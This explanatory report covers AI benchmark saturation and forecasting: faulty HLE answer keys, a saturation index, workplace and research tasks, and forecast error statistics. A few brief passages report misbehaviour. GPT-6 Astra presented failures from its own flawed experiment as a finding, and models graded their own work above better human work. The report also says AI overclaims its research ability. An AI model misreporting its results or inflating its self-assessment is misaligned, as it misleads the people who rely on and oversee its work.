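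*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole test, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Answerers had to say how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that the two models may use different computing routines on a graphics chip and get slightly different numbers, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

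Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table covers the questions without images. "Changed questions" are those where the question itself or its answer changed.

| Model | Whole test, before | Whole test, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
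| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that about 26% of the test had changed. The other models' gains imply similar percentages.

After the repairs, all four models did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. This suggests that many of those questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were especially hard. However, Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and fix faults, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

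Correcting the answer keys hardly changed the ranking of the models. Wrong keys are therefore a bigger problem for forecasting the record score than for identifying the best model.

### HLE's scores since 2025

Scores rose quickly after the release.

| System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | Full set, early 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | Full set |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full set |
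| Best on Scale Labs' leaderboard | 54.8% | Full set, autumn 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools, November 2026 |

The last score, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is not directly comparable with the others. With tools such as a search engine, a model can look up obscure facts, but it may also find the published questions and answers unless the tester blocks those pages.

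A score of 74.2% may be close to the ceiling. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a perfect system matched the faulty answer key on a fifth of them, about as often as the best models in the table did, the ceiling would be about 79%. The makers' own figure of 15.4% faulty questions would put it near 85%. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would expect 26 points of possible improvement when there may be only 5 to 11.

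HLE's makers maintain a second version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to once models reach the highest score that errors in the original allow. In HLE-Rolling's September 2026 update, they corrected more errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set.

They have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs HLE-Diamond without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its October 2026 result for Claude Opus 5.5 was 68%. The company cautions against comparing such scores with its earlier HLE results, which covered 2,158 questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images. A trend line joining the two sets of scores would reflect the change of test as well as any progress by the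 models.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is narrower than HLE, and its problems take longer to solve. Elliot Glazer and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for Epoch AI. They commissioned new problems from mathematicians and required answers that a program could check. The original problems fall into three tiers, from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of harder research problems.

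The record on the first three tiers rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, almost exactly the median forecast in the 2025 survey.

Experts wrote FrontierMath's problems, but Epoch AI's June 2026 update still addressed faults in 42% of them, a larger share than the most common estimates for HLE. A problem that takes a specialist several days to solve may take another specialist just as long to check, and few people are qualified to check it. Anyone fitting a trend to FrontierMath scores should start a new series after the update, or use only models that Epoch AI has tested on the repaired problems.

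### The cost of hard questions

HLE's prize money works out to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but the full cost was much higher because the prizes did not cover the reviewers, the organisers' time or running the models. Contributors also did a great deal of unpaid work, making about 28 attempts for every question in the final public set. If each attempt took an hour, that would be 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work.

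This method takes more work as models improve. About 19% of attempts got past the 2024 models. If only 5% got past today's models, contributors would need almost four times as many attempts to produce the same number of candidates. Questions with wrong answer keys would also make up a larger share of those candidates, because better models filter out more of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones.

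Repairing a benchmark takes additional expert work. Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts independently propose corrections to each repairable question, then had a third group choose between them. They still could not settle 28% of the test.

### An index of saturation

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. Their index measures how closely the leading scores cluster, not how near they are to the ceiling, so it counts stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. The calculation has three steps:

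SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best, and m is the effective number of questions. SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, so R is the size of the gap relative to the noise. S is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n, where n is the number of questions, rather than to n itself, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using n would give the largest ones tiny standard errors. With √n, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7, which they call high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reach 0.9.

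### How much the index depends on one choice

Consider a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 89%.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (√400) | 9.3 points | 0.32 | 0.90 | Very high |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 1.45 | 0.12 | Low |

The same scores put the benchmark in the highest of five categories or the second lowest, depending on the effective size used. The benchmark would count as highly saturated even if the fifth-best model trailed by almost 6 points with an effective size of 20, but by only about 1.2 points with all 400 questions.

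HLE is an even clearer case. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the best score is 54.8% and the fifth-best is 44.5%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the two models are easy to tell apart. But the formula for S uses the square root of the number of questions, which is 50 instead of 2,500, and this gives S = 0.34, or moderate saturation. With all 2,500 questions, S is practically zero.

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. The figure of 29 out of 60 could be very different under another reasonable definition.

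Even with all the questions in the 400-question example, R is 1.45, below the 1.96 that a conventional 95% test requires, so the two models would still be statistically indistinguishable despite the "low" label.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Suppose only the best model solves 20 of the questions, only the fifth-best solves another 8, and the models agree on the other 372. The gap is still 3 points, but its standard error is √28 questions, or 1.3 points, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors and passes the test. Calculating this requires each model's answers to individual questions, which leaderboards rarely publish.

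### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues considered many benchmark properties together and found that age and test size had the most consistent relationship with saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and benchmarks with larger tests tended to be less saturated.

The evidence that benchmarks become more saturated with age is weak. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The study also compared different benchmarks at one time rather than following each one as it aged. Most of the sample had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and developers may stop reporting a test once it no longer separates their models. That would remove some old, saturated benchmarks and make the effect of age look smaller than it is. Still, the 43% figure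 shows that many benchmarks become highly saturated within two years.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. If the best and fifth-best scores stay at 92% and 89%, S is 0.95 for a test with 100 questions, 0.90 with 400 and 0.59 with 10,000. A larger test does measure small differences better, but its lower S doesn't show that models take longer to master it.

Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation. If firm, that finding would matter a great deal, because private tests cost more to run and outsiders can't check their answer keys. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large benefit. Even if secrecy halved the chance of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, making them look no better than the public ones. Secrecy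 could also prevent inflated scores without slowing saturation, because models may become good at the task itself.

Other common precautions showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. However, tests written or selected by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

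### Extending a benchmark's life

When a benchmark saturates, testers can drop it. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from its main index in September 2026 for this reason. Testers can also remove only the easiest tasks. Artificial Analysis cut the 30 problems in the physics benchmark CritPt that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40.

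This filter is much gentler than HLE's. If one of those seven models solved all 30 dropped problems and scored 80% on the full 70, it would score (56 − 30)/40, or 65%, on the rest. One that scored 60% would fall to 30%. The order stays the same, but the gap grows from 20 points to 35. The dropped problems did not distinguish between these models, so removing them loses little information. A forecaster only needs to know which version a score refers to.

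Stricter scoring can also lower scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when the scoring required consistent success across a family.

Much of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers at once. A model that succeeds 97% of the time on each of four independent prompts will get all four right 88.5% of the time. Grouping the answers this way adds no information about the model's basic success rate. A tester could estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.73 percentage points from 544 separate prompts, or 0.75 points from the same prompts grouped into 136 all-or-nothing families. The stricter score is more useful if failures cluster in certain families,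 or if a user needs a system that is right every time. It also gives forecasters a record score further below 100%, but a tester who wants to measure small improvements more precisely still needs more prompts or harder ones.

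## Which tasks were still hard in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had nearly solved many of the tests from earlier forecasting contests. They still did worse than skilled people at some longer, messier work, including research tasks, paid design projects and a strategy game on its hardest setting.

### Work at a research group

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Its researcher Anson Ho started this in February 2026 because all the benchmarks seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. He gave AI agents some of his own tasks and they failed every one, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

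Epoch AI ran a larger version in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

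The graders checked the models' work against a list of requirements they would also apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model would need to meet 100% before Epoch AI could hand it a task. If an employee had submitted any of this work, the group would have rejected it or asked for changes.

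*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, included results for two newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The table lists the leading scores alongside Epoch AI's capability index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2.

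| Model | Capability index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | About 174 | 65% |

The index would have predicted these results poorly. The two November models have roughly equal index scores but are 17 points apart on Epoch AI's work, and OpenAI's newer model did no better at that work than its older one. Some of these results could be due to chance. If a model's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points, and the gap between two models is even less certain.

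A model that scores 82% may be able to do less than 82% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. It may also complete fewer than 82% of tasks, since one unmet requirement is enough to fail a task.

Many of the failures involved poor judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but made a chart that was too crowded to read easily. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

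No model passed any task, but that result depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates charting in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always fail the ones that remain, even as they take over more of the staff's work. A forecaster would learn more from the number of tasks removed each year than from the number passed.

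### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each, and the clients paid about $600 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). Most of the projects are visual or involve sound. One project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

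The best automation rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in late 2025 and 4% in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 then reached 15.8%, roughly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The record had risen from about 6 of 240 projects at the benchmark's release to 38.

The 15.8% result dates from about eight months after the benchmark's release, and two newer versions of Fable have come out since. The record rose by 2.0 in log-odds over those eight months. Another five months at the same pace would bring it to about 39%, so forecasters should not treat 15.8% as the state of the art in December 2026.

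Better test conditions explain some of the rise. In the first evaluations, models had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time of the Fable 5 result, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. A second AI agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. But more time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 4% after an earlier upgrade of this kind.

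The human score on this benchmark is less obvious than it looks. The freelancer's own work is the standard, so it might seem that people score 100%. But suppose a second, equally good freelancer did every project. If the judges called a share t of the pairs ties and otherwise preferred each freelancer equally often, the second freelancer's work would be at least as good in

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

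of the cases. With ties on 14% of projects, that is 57%. A system could therefore match skilled freelancers while appearing to fail almost half the projects. At 15.8%, Fable 5 was well below even that level.

### Office work

Several tests simulate a working day or a piece of office work. They disagree widely about how hard such work is for AI.

ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which a system has to handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (December 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. These percentages fit 39 and 31 successes out of 56. If each model attempted each day once, the gap between the top two is about 1.6 standard errors, so Fable 5.2's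 lead could be due to chance.

Models scored far lower in mid-2026 on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, every model scored below 50%. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

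On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test of everyday computer use, scores are about as high as on ORGWorld. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. The record on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025 was also 72.6%, but this is a coincidence. Because the test changed, the matching scores do not show that computer use failed to improve in the nine months between them.

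### Research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a new machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. In the first version, models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced this method.

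As of October 2026, the best AI attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. For example, if the published technique raised a score from 50% to 70%, the best AI-designed technique would raise it to 53%. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" when asked whether it can automate this research.

This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it includes only researchers who published a technique that worked, and leaves out those who spent the same months on ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also fall well short of 100%. The evidence comes from a single technique, and the test will need a new one whenever models have learned about the previous one.

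In other fields, AI systems have solved problems that no person had. In September, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many other problems the systems tried, since a system could solve famous problems while failing at most of those it attempts.

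The two kinds of research also differ in what counts as success. A mathematician who chooses an open problem starts with a precise question, and others can check the proof. In InnovationEval, a model has to decide which idea is worth testing and when to abandon it. Epoch AI's staff saw models struggle with the same decisions in their own research tasks.

### Puzzle games and a hacking test

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, was one of the tests that stopped being hard in 2026. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access to the model, called the test completely saturated.

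The jump may be smaller than it looks in OpenAI's chart. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* explains that GPT-6 Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, while the older models' results in the chart came from less favourable conditions. However much the adapter contributed, the test has almost no headroom left. Its makers caution that saturating it does not prove general intelligence, though they consider the result a real advance in interactive reasoning.

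Models beat hacking tests almost as suddenly. In April 2026 a model first beat the smaller of two simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run.

### A strategy game at two difficulties

Current systems play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game, well at its basic difficulty but poorly at its hardest. Mantell and Stewart report results from SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the game by clicking on the screen. At the basic difficulty, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of their games, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, the best model in October, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

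The models may have read a lot about a game that is almost ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top players.

Models win more often in the sequel, but an estimate of how often they fail each stage puts them further behind top players there. Suppose a game has 50 equally risky stages, and a player who fails any of them loses. A model that wins 20% of games then survives each stage 96.8% of the time, while top players, who win 85%, survive each stage 99.7% of the time. The model fails a given stage about ten times as often as they do. The same calculation for the sequel gives a factor of about 20.

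These human figures come from the best players in the world. Most people would probably lose at the hardest setting too, so SpireClimb shows that models fall short of experts. They may already be better than the average player. Adjustable difficulty also helps forecasters, because when one setting saturates, another can still measure progress without new questions.

### Physical tasks and altered images

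All of these tests take place on a computer, so high scores on simulated office work don't show whether a robot could clean an office. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out work with physical objects and other people, which is most of what many jobs involve.

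Physical ability is also slower to measure. A tester can run a thousand copies of a computer task at once, but each physical trial needs a robot, a place to work and usually a person to put things back. A low score from a few trials may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly robots are improving.

Robustness to altered images improved more slowly than Hypermind's forecasters expected in 2022, but that result is more than four years old and is weak evidence that the task is still hard. Forecasters who relied on old results for MATH or ARC-AGI-3 would have been badly wrong.

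### What the remaining hard tasks have in common

Many of the tasks that models still fail would take a person hours or days, but length alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of professional work.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Who judges the work | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Human experts | 4% |
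| GDPval | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI grader with a checklist | 30% |

The two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents were harder for models than the seven-hour tasks in GDPval. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because GDPval measures how often a model matched or beat a professional, while APEX-Agents measures how well it met a checklist. But the tasks also differ in ways that could explain why the shorter ones were harder. GDPval provides all the necessary information and little else. In APEX-Agents, a model has to find what it needs among duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects, and the designers used language models to make the tasks harder.

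Some tasks that a program can grade were also still hard, such as winning at Slay the Spire. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only about 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs carried out by typing commands. That was about 20 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores on the test were rising quickly.

An automatic grader may instead affect how long a task stays hard. Companies can use it to train models as well as test them, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Both would make scores rise faster than the ability to do ordinary jobs. If this explanation is right, SpireClimb's hardest setting should saturate before Epoch AI's research tasks do.

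The feature that best fits the failures at Epoch AI is the need to judge what matters without being told. It would also explain the missed details in AA-Briefcase and the weak results on InnovationEval. It fits the Remote Labor Index less well, because those projects come with a client's brief, and Brand and Burnham attribute the long hours to fiddly details. The available tools also limit models there. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers they use, so they have to use a less capable substitute.

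### Whether tasks are hard to do or hard to score

A low score may reflect the grading as well as the system. Some failures are clear, such as when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery in its pilot experiment. Whether a chart is too cluttered is more a matter of taste, and a different employer might have accepted the same chart.

Rankings also depend on which tasks the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, despite its weakness in software engineering. Nine days earlier, Hong had put the same model 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings could be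 correct for the kinds of work they cover.

Using AI systems as judges would make grading cheaper, but Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. A model that can't identify the better report would give misleading scores and have trouble improving its own drafts. This kind of task may be hard to score automatically for the same reason it is hard for AI systems to do.

Human grading gets harder as the work improves. Mollick observes that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A grader can reject an unreadable file in seconds, but may need to repeat much of the analysis to find one missing detail in a polished report. Even at half an hour per judgement, three judges assessing all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would need a combined 360 hours for each new model.

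## How a shortage of hard benchmarks affects forecasts

Experts need a long time to write and grade the tests that still challenge AI systems, so people who run forecasting contests have few to choose from. The shortage makes forecasts less accurate and their accuracy harder to judge.

### Eight forecasts compared

The first year of the Hypermind contest and the 2025 survey together produced eight forecasts of percentage scores. RE-Bench, the survey's fifth benchmark, is not counted because it uses a different scale. A positive error means progress was faster than the median forecast.

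| Benchmark | Resolved | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 2022 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 2022 | At most 75.3% | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 2022 | At most 66.6% | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
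| SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 2025 | 35% (in fact 45%) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

A benchmark's record score can't fall, so the results on the two vision tests are upper limits on their starting scores. The MMLU figure isn't adjusted for guessing, and adjusting it would raise the error to 0.56.

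The errors average 11.8 points, and MATH accounts for 40% of the total. The OSWorld error is much larger than the SWE-bench Verified error in points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds, because SWE-bench Verified scores were nearer the top of the curve, where each point is a larger change in log-odds.

Six of the eight forecasts were too low. This is only weak evidence of a tendency to forecast too low, since eight fair coin tosses give at least six heads or at least six tails about 29% of the time.

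The errors seem to grow with headroom if FrontierMath is left out. With every ceiling set at 100%, the other seven benchmarks fall in almost the same order by headroom as by error in points, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means identical order). This calculation uses the upper limits as the vision tests' starting scores. Adding FrontierMath, which had the most headroom and the smallest error, cuts the correlation to 0.31.

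FrontierMath may be an exception only because of when people answered. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was roughly 10%, which was about 1.8 log-odds too low. That error is nearly as large as Hypermind's on MATH. If the table used this earlier forecast instead, the correlation would be 0.95.

A pattern that depends on a single date is not well established. The eight cases show that forecasters sometimes, but not always, miss badly on hard benchmarks. None of the eight benchmarks started near its ceiling, so these cases can't show that saturated benchmarks are easy to forecast.

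### Easy questions and apparent skill

When hard benchmarks are scarce, organisers may fill a contest with nearly solved ones. On the six benchmarks with known starting scores, the no-change forecast missed by 36.8 points on average and the median forecast by 14.7. If the organisers had added 24 questions about nearly solved benchmarks, and on each the record had risen by one point and the median forecast had missed by half a point, the average errors would have fallen to 8.2 and 3.3. Both methods would have looked more than four times as accurate without improving.

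A skill score partly protects against this. The median forecast's skill relative to a no-change forecast would have been 0.60 before the additions and 0.59 after, because the easy questions add little to the total error of either forecast.

When yes-or-no forecasts are scored without a baseline, easy questions can hide poor forecasts on hard ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 99% chance to each of 16 near-certain events and a 20% chance to each of four breakthroughs on hard tests, and all 20 happen. The average score is 0.13, well below the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but the average on the four hard questions is 0.64.

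Something similar happened in the Metaculus tournament. The scores Prieto published give the crowd an average of 0.79 on the 32 benchmark questions, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly. Five questions about WikiSQL, WikiText-103 and the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the records hardly moved, account for all of that. On the other 27 questions the crowd averaged −0.05, slightly worse than an even spread.

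Dropping the five best scores would lower any average, and three of these five results were at the bottom of the allowed range, which may have inflated their scores. But a tournament average that depends on three stalled records is a poor measure of insight into AI, because a record that doesn't change is easy to forecast whether or not the test has saturated.

Easy questions also distort comparisons between fields. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus' best forecasters had removed three times as much uncertainty as a naive version of a limit on forecasting skill derived from sports would allow. This is partly because even a lopsided match may be only 90 to 10, while an easy geopolitical question can be 99 to 1. Someone who knew those odds exactly would expect a Brier score of 0.09 on the match and 0.01 on the geopolitical question.

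Organisers of forecasting contests can limit the effect of a shortage of hard benchmarks by scoring different kinds of question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how ForecastBench, a continuing test of language models' forecasting, calculates accuracy for each type of question and then averages the results, so that a type with many questions doesn't dominate the overall score. A contest on benchmark progress could likewise average separate results for benchmarks with scores above and below, say, 80% of their ceilings.

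### One release can decide several questions

Forecasters in a contest with only a few informative questions may in effect be predicting just one or two model releases. In June 2023, for example, versions of GPT-4 held both of the records that counted, on MMLU and MATH.

The release date of a result can affect forecast error as much as the quality of the result. First-year errors in the Hypermind contest averaged 13.5 points. If Google had published Minerva's MATH score one day later, the crowd's MATH forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 too low, and the average error would have been 5.6 points.

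Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of questions. If the errors on n questions all have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. A hundred benchmarks would be worth slightly less than two, so adding more tests that the same models will settle soon stops helping.

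This makes calibration very slow to check. It takes about 30 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time. If each year's benchmarks provide as much information as two independent questions, that would take 15 years of contests. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it would have to be far lower for annual contests to test calibration quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

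Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem either, because they forecast the same few benchmarks. Hypermind, Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU, and the Forecasting Research Institute again found scores well above what participants had expected. This is good evidence that different groups shared a view of language models, but their errors concerned the same few advances. In 2025, the small Metaculus crowd and the larger survey both forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. AI Futures Project notes that its own overestimate on SWE-bench Verified mirrored the survey's. All three overestimates reflect the same unexpectedly slow year on that benchmark.

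### New tests have short histories

Replacing a saturated test with a hard one makes the outcome uncertain again but removes the past scores that a forecaster would use to estimate a trend. When the 2025 survey opened, the scores on FrontierMath were 1% for three OpenAI models and 2% for two others. Forecasters could not estimate a useful trend from these scores, which Binksmith and colleagues describe as results from a preliminary evaluation with a single trial.

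The cost of a short history is easy to calculate. Suppose a benchmark gets one new result a month, the log-odds rise in a straight line, and each result differs from that line by about 0.3 through chance. A forecaster fits a line to n results and extends it to a date d months from the middle of the history. The standard error of the forecast is

0.3 × √(1/n + d²/S),

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the result dates from their average. With four monthly results, the error a year after the last one is 1.8 log-odds. With 25 results, it is 0.2. If the line points to a score of 50%, one standard error either way covers 14% to 86% in the first case and 45% to 55% in the second.

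These figures overstate both forecasters' accuracy because they are based on the assumption that the trend is straight. They also leave out the distortion from filtering questions against current models, which lowers the earliest scores.

Waiting for a longer history leaves fewer difficult forecasts to make. Suppose the record score on a test starts at 5% and rises by 2.1 log-odds a year, the rate on OSWorld in 2025. The record will be about 30% after one year, 78% after two and 97% after three. A forecaster who insists on a year of data can make one difficult year-ahead forecast, from 30%, and then a much easier one, from 78%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so many tests may allow only one difficult forecast.

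A capability index can supply a longer trend, but a new test's position on that scale is uncertain at first.

### Replacing a test breaks the series

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the data. The audit covers 62 selected systems and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Predicting time horizons from training computation requires both numbers for the same systems, and only seven of the 62 systems had both. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had estimates of training computation, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but only eight had an estimate of training computation, and none of the closed systems from 2026 did. A forecaster can't treat these gaps as random, because companies decide what to disclose.

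Costa then examined whether METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 of its task suite had changed the scale. Seven systems had horizons on both. Costa took the logarithm of each horizon and fitted

new = a + b × old.

If b is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and doubling times stay the same. Costa estimated b at 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Leaving out any one system gave estimates between 1.13 and 1.28.

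With a slope of 1.21, each doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on version 1.0 would then become 5.8 months on version 1.1 (5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval). A forecaster who joined the two series could mistake the change of tasks for faster progress. METR's published estimate of the doubling time since 2019 fell less than the central figure of 5.8 months implies, from roughly seven months to 196 days (about 6.4 months).

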